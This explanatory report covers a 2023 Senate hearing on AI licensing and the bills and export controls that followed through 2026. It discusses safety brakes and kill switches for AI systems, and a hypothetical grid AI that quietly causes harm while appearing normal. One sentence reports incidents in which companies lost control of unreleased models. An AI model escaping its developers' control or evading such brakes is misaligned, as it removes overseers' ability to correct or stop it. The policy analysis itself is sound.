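# The September 2023 Senate hearing on AI legislation with Brad Smith, William Dally and Woodrow Hartzog

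## The hearing and the framework it was called to discuss

On 12 September 2023 the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. A few days earlier the two had published the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a short blueprint for an American AI law. Its main proposal was to require companies to get a government licence before building or releasing certain AI systems. The senators put the framework to three witnesses: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

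The subject was new to most of the senators. ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request), had been released less than ten months earlier.

### What a hearing can do

Senators use hearings to question people and draw attention to proposals, but cannot pass anything at one. According to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, a committee may hold a legislative hearing before anyone has introduced a bill, and need not draft one afterwards. This session was a legislative hearing of that kind, although its title included the word "oversight". In Congress, an oversight hearing examines how the executive branch carries out existing policy. Blumenthal wanted a new law, and in his opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight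 of A.I.* (2025), he described the hearings as "a means to that end".

Blumenthal ran the hearing as chair of a subcommittee, but he had very little control over the later steps needed to make a law. A committee normally has to hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The Senate and the House must then pass identical text and send it to the president. In the Senate, the majority leader usually brings bills to the floor, and ending debate on them usually takes three-fifths of the senators. A bill can also advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

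He and Hawley had already held two hearings on AI that year. At the first, on 16 May, Blumenthal opened with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice, then disclosed that software trained on his speeches had produced the sound and ChatGPT had written the words. The licensing idea first appears in the series in the printed record of that day, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above "a threshold of capabilities". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for independent scientists to examine systems before release, in something like a clinical trial.

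Blumenthal did not mention licences in his opening statement in May. By the second hearing, on 25 July, he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he put a licensing regime first among the rules he thought both parties could support. Two of that day's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, backed licences in their opening statements, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records. The third, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for compulsory safety tests before release, some of them run by outside parties and government security experts. Most of the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published six weeks later was on the July list, but they dropped one item, a legal limit on the use of AI in nuclear warfare.

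### The framework's five parts

The senators announced the framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text, available from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, is about 500 words long. It is a statement of principles, without the definitions, penalties or dates of a bill. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Blumenthal told the hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated it to attract comment.

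The first part concerns licences. Two groups of companies would have to register with an independent oversight body: those that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the example, and those that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. That wording takes in both Altman's proposal to license powerful models and Montgomery's preference for regulating risky uses. To hold a licence, a developer would have to

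- register information about its models;
- keep up programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment and governing data;
- report adverse incidents.

The body could audit applicants and would work with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because regulators who expect to work for an industry later may go easy on it.

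In the framework, the senators did not say on what grounds the body could refuse a licence, or how capable a model had to be to count as sophisticated. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that lawmakers would need to define key elements before they could appropriately license AI firms. Two years later, Blumenthal and Hawley set a numerical threshold in a separate bill on evaluating advanced AI before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

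Under the second part, on legal accountability, the oversight body could act against AI companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harm. Individuals could also sue the companies directly (a private right of action). Congress would prohibit sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) of real people without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference. It would also clarify that AI falls outside Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which largely protects online platforms from lawsuits over content that other people post. Lawyers disagreed over whether Section 230 covered text and images that a company's own AI produces.

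The two senators had already introduced a bill on that last point. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) and the copy of the bill held by AGORA (2023) are both dated 14 June 2023, and at the July hearing Blumenthal spoke of the bill as already introduced. Miller's *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I.* (2023), a report for the news site Tech Policy Press, mistakenly links the bill's formal introduction to the September hearing. The subcommittee had little control over the bill, which the Senate referred to the Commerce Committee rather than Judiciary. Opposition on the Senate floor later blocked it, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*.

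The third part, on national security, is one sentence long. Congress would use sanctions, export controls (legal limits on selling specified technology to other countries) and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The United States had begun restricting sales of high-performance chips to China in October 2022, so this part would have extended an existing policy.

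The transparency part is much more detailed. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, in plain language, to users and to deployers, the companies that use someone else's AI system. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to identify deepfakes as artificial, with an embedded watermark or by some other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models, including reports of serious incidents.

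The last part, on consumers and children, would give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and put strict limits on generative AI involving children. Companies that deploy AI in high-risk or consequential situations would also have to build in "safety brakes". At the hearing, Smith used the term for a way to stop an AI system that goes wrong, like a circuit breaker in a house. The senators' examples protect individuals instead of stopping a system. People would be told when AI makes a decision about them, particularly an adverse one, and would have a right to have a human review it.

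The framework barely covers jobs. Its only provision on the subject would have the oversight body monitor and report on AI's effects on employment. Blumenthal, who called mass unemployment his nightmare, admitted in his opening statement that the framework did not deal with it directly. The text supports that description, although two hours later he told the witnesses that the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers".

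### The witnesses and the week

The three witnesses had different stakes in these proposals. The framework would affect Smith's company most broadly, since Microsoft, as he told the senators, both develops and deploys AI. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, whose GPT-4 the senators had used as their example of a model that should need a licence. Dally had chaired Stanford's computer science department before he joined Nvidia in 2009. Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel and on which developers train and run most large AI models, so the national security part of the framework directly concerned what Nvidia could sell and to whom. Hartzog, who had no product at stake, had studied law and technology for a decade and drew on research with colleagues at the Cordell Institute, a policy centre at Washington University in St.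 Louis.

No government agency, trade union or children's organisation testified, but Blumenthal entered letters from the California Privacy Protection Agency and the Center for AI and Digital Policy into the record.

Seven of the subcommittee's eleven members attended. The Democrats were Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and Jon Ossoff of Georgia; the Republicans were Hawley, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They came and went because the Senate was voting that afternoon. Blumenthal limited first-round turns to five minutes, down from seven at the earlier hearings, which left little time to follow up on evasive answers.

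Earlier the same day, the White House had announced that eight more companies were joining a set of voluntary commitments on AI: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Microsoft had signed in July along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI, so both companies with witnesses at the hearing were now signatories. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. They also agreed to develop ways of marking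 AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Several of these promises, especially those on testing and watermarking, closely match the framework. The framework would have added someone to enforce them. The White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action", and Blumenthal had complained in July that the first round was "unspecific and unenforceable".

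The next day Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums, a closed meeting between senators and technology executives. Smith and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to attend. At the hearing, Hawley pointedly thanked Smith for also answering questions in public. Blumenthal was more diplomatic and called the two efforts complementary. He had reason to be diplomatic, since Schumer had published his own AI framework in June and had the main say over which bills reached the floor.

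### How far the senators agreed

None of the seven argued for leaving AI unregulated. Blumenthal said that "there will be regulation" and hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Inside Privacy reported that he had earlier spoken to the Connecticut news site CTInsider of having a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by then. That was a much more cautious goal, because two senators can write a proposal by December but cannot control when both chambers pass a law.

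Hawley's main fear was that Congress would repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with social media. In his view, it had handed that technology to the world's largest corporations and let them experiment on children, with results that were "nearly an unmitigated disaster". He doubted his colleagues as much as the companies, and had said in July that the Senate talked a great deal about large technology firms but made "absolutely zero movement" towards bringing serious legislation to the floor.

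Klobuchar had a narrower and more immediate proposal, a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections, which she, Hawley and two other senators had introduced that day. Hartzog had warned the senators against "half measures", his term for safeguards that are necessary but not sufficient. Hirono asked what that could mean for a technology that anyone can use for anything, when other regulators already cover many of the activities involved. Smith replied that somebody would have to define the difference between a half measure and a full one, but he was willing to bet that everyone agreed half measures were not good enough.

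Kennedy expressed the bluntest doubt, saying the Senate was "not nearly ready to be able to craft a bill" that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose. He said most senators knew little about AI beyond a general impression that it could make life better if it did not make it worse first. He expected baby steps, such as his own bill with the Democrat Brian Schatz, which would give consumers the right to know when a "robot" had produced what they were looking at, and who owned the robot.

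Kennedy argued the point only briefly, but later testimony gave it some support. When Ossoff asked how a statute should define the systems it regulates, Smith called this one of the critical questions that people in industry, government and universities were still trying to answer, and Dally called it a tough one. A bill by December was a very ambitious target if the president of Microsoft and the chief scientist of Nvidia could not say which systems it should cover.

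### The documents

The Government Publishing Office printed the official record, S. Hrg. 118-154, in 2025. It contains the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements (longer written versions of what they said aloud), and their answers to questions for the record, which senators send in writing after a hearing. Committees usually post prepared testimony soon after a hearing, but often without the questioning, according to the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees*. Miller published a full transcript the day after the hearing. It is useful but has errors, such as humans deciding how much power to "seed" to AI models, where the official text has "cede".

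Going by the page numbers in the official table of contents, Dally's written answers take up one page, Smith's four and Hartzog's thirty-five. Smith's matter more than their length suggests because he put off answering several of Hawley's questions at the hearing, including whether Microsoft engineers in China could see data that American children had typed into its Bing chatbot. When pressed to raise the chatbot's minimum age on the spot, he said his colleagues had one rule for him: "Don't go out and make news without talking to them first."

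## Microsoft's case for licences and safety brakes

Smith backed the framework more fully than either of the other witnesses. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), he endorsed the framework's licensing regime because, he argued, nobody could reliably predict what the newest models would do. The models were so complex, he wrote, that developers could often find the limits of their abilities only in practice, for example through a controlled release to users. Microsoft tested its models and set its own standards, but he thought the risks were too serious to leave to self-regulation.

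### A different rule for each layer

Smith divided AI technology into three layers. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat. For most of these, he wanted regulators to enforce existing laws. For example, the law against racial discrimination in mortgage lending applies whether a loan officer or software reviews a borrower's file. Regulators and courts would still have to work out how to apply statutes that mostly predate AI.

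The trained models that power the applications form the layer below them. Most models at the time did a single job, such as translating text or recognising patterns in images, and Smith saw no need for new legislation on those. He wanted licences only for developers of frontier models, which can do a wide range of tasks and are harder to predict.

The bottom layer is the cloud, the data centres where developers train and run their models. Operators of data centres that handle frontier models would need their own licence. To get one, they would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, know who their customers are, and be able to stop an AI system that controls something critical.

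Smith suggested that a licensed model developer might have to

- test a model extensively before release, using experts from inside and outside the company;
- notify the regulator before large training runs;
- assess the risks, looking especially for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- share information with the regulator about anything that affects safety;
- monitor the model after release, to check that it works as intended and stays under human control.

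He said a licensing regime "may require" most of these, which committed Microsoft to the principle of licensing but to few of the terms. He also did not say how safe a model would have to be to pass.

### Safety brakes

Smith wanted an extra safeguard for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and compared it to the brake in a lift. Elisha Otis developed a brake that would catch a lift if its cables failed, and cities soon made such brakes compulsory. Smith wanted Congress to require a similar safeguard for AI before it became common in power grids, transport and emergency services. He acknowledged that few AI systems controlled such infrastructure in 2023.

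Under the proposal, regulators would first decide which AI systems needed a safety brake. Smith suggested starting with highly capable systems that met four criteria: they take decisions or actions affecting large networks, they process or direct physical inputs and outputs, they operate at least semi-autonomously, and their failure could cause large-scale harm. An AI system that runs a power grid meets all four. It manages the supply to millions of people, reads voltages and opens switches, acts without waiting for an engineer to approve each step, and could black out a whole region. An AI that controls the heating in one office building also reads sensors and acts on its own, but it affects no large network, and its failure would at worst make the occupants uncomfortable.

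The developer would then have to build a brake into the grid system. The design could vary, but the brake would have to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or switch off the AI if it behaved in unintended ways. The electricity company, as the deployer, would have to test the system regularly and prove that its staff could operate the brake. It could run the system only in a licensed data centre, whose operator could intervene another way if the built-in brake failed.

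The comparison with lifts is flawed because a lift is safe once it stops, while a power grid has to keep running. Engineers or simpler software would have to take over as soon as the AI was switched off. Smith did not explain how they would do that, or how a company would keep its engineers in practice after years of leaving the work to a machine. The brake also depends on detecting the fault. A blackout is obvious, but an AI that was slowly overloading equipment might look normal for weeks.

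### Know your customer, cloud and content

Smith used the name "KY3C" for three duties: know your customer, know your cloud and know your content. The first comes from banking, where firms must identify their customers so that they do not unknowingly move money for criminals or terrorists. Smith wanted data centre operators to know who was using a highly capable model, at least for high-risk or sensitive purposes. Model developers, and companies offering very sensitive applications, might have the same duty.

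"Know your cloud" would require developers to run highly capable models only in licensed data centres, because an attacker who broke into a poorly protected data centre could tamper with its models. "Know your content" would require deployers to tell people when AI had produced or altered images, sound or video, at least where the risk of harm was significant.

Smith wanted more than identity checks, which would not achieve much on their own because a person with a genuine name and a valid credit card can still ask a model for help with a crime. He wanted to build on the work of large cloud companies, which were already searching for signs of abuse and disabling suspicious accounts. He accepted that Congress would have to weigh such monitoring against privacy and freedom of expression.

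### Who would need a licence, and for what

The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows that much of this scheme was still undecided. Ossoff asked whether a law should cover the most powerful current models or every model above a fixed threshold, and Smith did not choose between them. A rule for the most powerful models would stop covering a model as soon as newer ones overtook it, even though it was no less dangerous than before. A fixed threshold would keep it covered, but would also catch more and more developers as computing became cheaper.

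Ossoff then asked whether the licence would permit training a model, selling access to it, or buying and using it. Smith answered that it should mostly be "a license to deploy". To clarify, Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before Microsoft could have it. Smith said it was more the latter, which implies that the company that built the model would need the licence before releasing it.

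In his written testimony, Smith took a broader position, that licensing should cover both development and deployment. The two positions are consistent if a developer has to report its training but needs permission only for release. At the hearing, Smith described a similar arrangement, in which developers would tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. But a regulator could then watch a company train a dangerous model without being able to stop it, and a company that kept the model for its own use would never need a licence.

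This gap has become much more important since 2023. In a letter of 16 September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before companies deployed models, whether internally or externally.

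Smith's written testimony relied mainly on existing law to govern AI applications, but at the hearing he told Blumenthal that the riskiest ones should need a licence too.

### GPT-12 and the virus model

Smith used an imagined future model, GPT-12, to explain how a licence to release might work. When Boeing builds a new aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify it as safe before United Airlines can fly it. GPT-12 would likewise need a safety certificate and a licence before anyone could use it. Smith thought industry standards for training, national regulation and international coordination would keep the process from slowing everything down. Common standards already allow an aircraft to fly from Brussels to New York without a refit, and he hoped that an AI system judged safe in one country could qualify as safe in another.

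The comparison explains the procedure well, but it makes certification sound easier than it would be. Engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, but developers could not predict what frontier models would do, which is why Smith wanted licences. Government examiners would have the same problem. Even in aviation, certification does not guarantee safety. Blumenthal mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve a redesign. The FAA had also certified the original design, and two of those aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people.

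Smith's other example creates a bigger problem for licensing. He said a model like GPT-4 might do 10,000 things well, and such models were relatively easy to regulate because they were expensive and there were only one, two or ten of them. But an academic might use fewer chips and less data to build an open-source model that did only four things well, and anybody could download and run it. If somebody could use it to create the next virus to spread around the planet, it would need safety controls too.

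A threshold based on size would miss that model, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. Lawmakers usually measure size by the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count and, for general-purpose models, tends to rise with ability. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the virus model took a thousandth of that, or 10^23. To cover it, Congress would have to lower the threshold a thousandfold, which would also require licences from many developers whose models did only harmless tasks such as summarising documents. The example is also in tension with Smith's own testimony, in which he had seen no need for new laws on models built for discrete tasks.

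Testing models for dangerous abilities would work better than measuring their size, but a regulator can only test models it knows about. Dally preferred to regulate uses with serious consequences, such as choosing a medical procedure. That would not solve this problem either, because someone making a biological weapon is unlikely to apply for permission. Smith called the problem a "conundrum" and did not offer a rule for solving it.

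### The objections

After the hearing, the technology news site GeekWire suggested to Smith that only some companies would have the lawyers and money to get through a licensing process. He replied that a regime open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards", and that he would require licences only for the most powerful applications and those with the greatest effect on people's rights. Fewer small firms would then need a licence, but this would not help those that did, because extensive testing costs a start-up about as much as it costs Microsoft. Government-funded testing might help, but Smith did not propose it.

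Dally made a related objection at the hearing, saying he wanted academics and entrepreneurs with good ideas to be able to release models "without huge barriers". He warned that people who could not build models in the United States would build them elsewhere.

Open-source models are harder still to fit into the scheme. Smith's testimony listed the effect on them among the details that needed more thought. He told Ossoff that Microsoft was building safety systems into its data centres to stop people from using open-source models there for serious harm. But this protects the public only from people who choose to use those data centres. Ossoff pointed out that somebody could load a small model onto an offline device, and Dally said that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive. There is no practical way to recall a published model, so a licence before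 release would be the government's best chance to intervene. A size threshold would also exempt the small developers in Smith's example.

Microsoft also stood to benefit from the rules Smith proposed. It could afford every licence on his list, and "know your cloud" would send other developers to licensed data centres, which Microsoft was well placed to provide. Quartz (2023) reported that other leaders in the AI industry also wanted licensing, which does little to ease the suspicion that large companies were asking for rules their smaller competitors could not meet. Still, Bengio and Russell had supported licences in July on safety grounds, and Smith's rules would have bound Microsoft at all three layers. Whether the rules protected the public or established companies would depend mostly on details he left open, particularly the threshold and the cost of compliance.

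Smith called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk situations but said it would be a mistake to expect a single agency or licence to deal with every use of AI. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and would therefore need its own ability to assess AI. Blumenthal agreed that existing agencies had a role but wanted an oversight body to adapt their rules and write new ones.

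### Microsoft's position after the hearing

Smith told GeekWire that he expected the executive branch to move first and that Congress might start to advance legislation in 2024. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no licensing law by then.

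The mood in Washington had changed by 8 May 2025, when Smith appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with Altman and the heads of the computing companies AMD and CoreWeave. His testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), opened with the claim that AI could become "the most useful tool for people ever invented". Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025) reported that he would ask for faster federal permits for the energy AI needed and more government data to train it. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), all four executives urged a hands-off approach. But Smith still supported standards. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, he said yes, while Altman said they could be helpful but he did not think they were needed, according to the committee's *Senator Cantwell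 Q&A* (2025).

In 2026 Smith again pressed for binding rules. Stan's *Brad Smith* (2026) reported in July that he had criticised Washington for regulating AI without transparent rules, after the government abruptly used export controls on Anthropic and OpenAI. In October he told the BBC that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and called for global rules led by Britain, according to Constantin's *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (2026). He wanted developers to have an emergency brake and to report incidents, as Revell's *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (2026) also noted. Mills's *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (2026) reported that he also wanted independent, government-led evaluation before release. This is close to the licence he supported in 2023, but it would be a licence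 only if a bad evaluation kept the product off the market.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under it, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced models, and developers that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This was closer to a compulsory test than to Smith's licence. The bill also used a size threshold of the kind that would miss his virus model.

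By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). The one most like Smith's safety brake is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Smith's brake would have applied to systems in critical infrastructure and been operated by the companies running them. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of any AI system capable of catastrophic harm.

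Three broader proposals were under consideration by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them for the newsletter Transformer. Each of the proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release | Status in early December 2026 |
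|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's licence (2023) | Experts inside and outside the company | Developer needs a licence first | Testimony only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy programme | Developer must take part in testing first | Introduced September 2025 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval first | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
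| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised bill |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to what Smith described in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Putting the process into law would at least address Smith's complaint about the lack of transparent rules.

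The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond Smith's licence. Its sponsors had outlined it two weeks earlier in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would close the gap in a licence that applies only to release. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but the drawback is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

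The proposals also differ over who should set the safety standards. Smith's proposal began with industry standards. The coalition in the ARI letter insisted that the government should set them, arguing that technology companies had shown they could not be trusted to write their own rules. The SAFE AI Act also gives the government this role. The proposals differ on state law too. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws, whereas none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

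None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If the MONITOR Act lapses, Schiff would have to reintroduce it a month after first introducing it, but in a Congress controlled by his own party.

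## Nvidia's case against relying on chip controls

Dally thought U.S. chip controls could achieve much less than the senators hoped. Nvidia stood to lose a lot of business from the export restrictions in the senators' framework, but after three more years of controls, much of what he said can now be checked.

### Dally's argument

In his written testimony, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), Dally argued that AI was already too widely available to contain, because researchers publish their algorithms, many tools and models are open source, and anyone can send software across the world in seconds. At the hearing he added that people could carry a trained model on a USB drive, or train one in a data centre in any country.

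Dally argued against relying on withholding chips to control AI, even though chips are much harder to copy. He said no nation or company held a chokepoint, a stage of production controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it. American chips might be the most efficient and easiest to use, he said, but companies in Asia and Europe also made chips that could run AI.

Dally thought that refusing to sell chips could even backfire. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he says that a chip's usefulness depends more on its software than on the chip itself. If Nvidia had to turn customers away, they might buy from a company in Singapore, for example. Programmers would then write their software for that company's chips, making them more attractive to other customers, and technological leadership would move to Singapore.

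Dally concluded that governments could regulate how people use and deploy a model but would find it hard to regulate who creates one, because developers could go elsewhere. He wrote that safety rules would need "the participation of every major power" to be effective, but when he spoke at the hearing, he asked more vaguely for multilateral cooperation.

Dally also softened his position on licences. His prepared text said that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" be subject to licensing, but at the hearing he said they "could" be, "when necessary". Both times he meant fields such as medicine and aviation, where people already need licences, rather than the licence Smith proposed for the most powerful models. Still, the change dropped Nvidia's endorsement of a small part of what the senators wanted and left the company uncommitted.

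Dally's point about software is persuasive, but it weakens his claim that there was no chokepoint. If programmers' habits could one day make a Singaporean chip dominant, they were already protecting Nvidia from competitors. Nvidia had spent 17 years building CUDA, the platform on which programmers write software for its chips, and Dally said its community had more than four million developers. A customer who switched to another chip would have to replace or rewrite much of its CUDA software.

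The other suppliers were also less available than he implied. Nvidia's American competitors had to follow the same export rules, which since October 2022 had covered many advanced chips that foreign companies made with American technology.

### The replies at the hearing

Blumenthal compared the problem to nuclear proliferation. The United States cooperates with adversaries on nuclear safety, he said, but still uses export controls to stop American companies from helping their nuclear programmes. Dally answered that AI had no equivalent chokepoint. The comparison works better for chips than for models, which are files. An advanced chip, like a centrifuge for enriching uranium, is a physical object that few factories can make.

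Smith objected to the idea that a sale is acceptable because somebody else would make it anyway. He said companies and countries had to be clear about how they wanted people to use their technology, and should turn down sales that would help a buyer abuse other people's rights. If Microsoft lost business as a result, that was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Hartzog agreed, adding that the United States should not want to win a race to violate human rights. This is a good answer to the moral question, but Dally was predicting that buyers could easily find another supplier. If he was right, refusing to sell would keep an American company from taking part in the abuse but would do little to prevent it.

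Smith also proposed controlling exports of chips, cloud services and models together. He asked the senators to imagine a country, not China, that the government had qualms about but where it still wanted American technology. Nvidia could ship chips there to a data centre run by a trusted, licensed company. That company would run the model securely, check who its customers were and block certain uses. The government could then keep some influence over the chips after they left the United States. Microsoft would have been an obvious candidate to run the data centres.

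Most AI companies rent their computing power through the cloud, so a Chinese company that could not import chips might rent them in another country. Blumenthal raised this concern, saying that anyone leasing out a supercomputer needed to make sure the customer was not the People's Liberation Army. American export controls at the time dealt mainly with chip shipments, and the government did not directly restrict this kind of rental until three years later.

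### Microsoft in China

Hawley doubted that Microsoft could be trusted to protect American technology. The company had run a research laboratory in Beijing since the late 1990s and, by his figure, had 10,000 employees in China. Smith accepted the number but denied that staff were moving back and forth between Microsoft and Chinese state-owned businesses. He said China provided only 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, and Hawley suggested that the company could therefore afford to leave. Smith replied that General Motors' trade secrets were safer in an American company's data centre in China than in a Chinese one, to which Hawley responded that he did not want General Motors building cars in China either.

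Hawley also asked about MS-Celeb, a database of 10 million faces that Microsoft released in 2016 without the consent of the people in it. He said China had used it to train facial recognition software. Smith did not know whether that was true, and Microsoft's later written answers did not settle it. The company retired the database in 2019 and had no record of where the people who downloaded it were located.

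According to the written answers, the laboratory did not work with researchers from Chinese military institutes or on sensitive subjects such as facial recognition. But it published its research for anyone to use. This supports Dally's point about algorithms, because restricting research partners cannot keep a method from the Chinese army if the army can read about it in a journal.

Smith had told Hawley he did not believe that engineers in China could see what American children typed into Bing Chat. In its written reply, however, Microsoft said that engineers outside the United States could obtain chats without the account details when they needed them for their work, though they had no standing access to chats linked to people's names. People often identify themselves in what they type, so removing the account details does not necessarily make a conversation anonymous. Hawley had asked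 in writing whether employees in China had ever accessed Americans' personal data, and Microsoft did not answer yes or no.

Microsoft reported that Chinese law enforcement made 25 legal requests for data in 2021 and 2022, and that it rejected all of them. The company deserves credit for that, although the figure covers only requests that Microsoft itself received. A separate company ran the data centres for Microsoft's business cloud in China, under a contract that required it to follow Microsoft's policies on government requests.

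In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers for that work. Hawley had asked about Bing records, not defense systems, but he had been right to ask who could reach the data as well as where Microsoft stored it.

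### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that were both very powerful and very fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections, which it could still sell legally. In October 2023, a month after the hearing, the government closed that gap by setting limits based mainly on computing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits.

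The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, was the closest the government came to Smith's plan. It covered chips, data centres and the weights of the most advanced closed models. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and trusted companies could qualify to build data centres abroad. Smith supported the security standards but objected to the quantity limits, which he said would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. Dally had made a very similar argument in 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies would have had to comply.

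The Trump administration then changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which in effect stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued against the H200 sales and estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

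In November 2026 the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres using these chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The government also began requiring licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It largely exempted American-owned buyers there, an approach similar to Smith's plan to send chips to data centres run by trusted companies.

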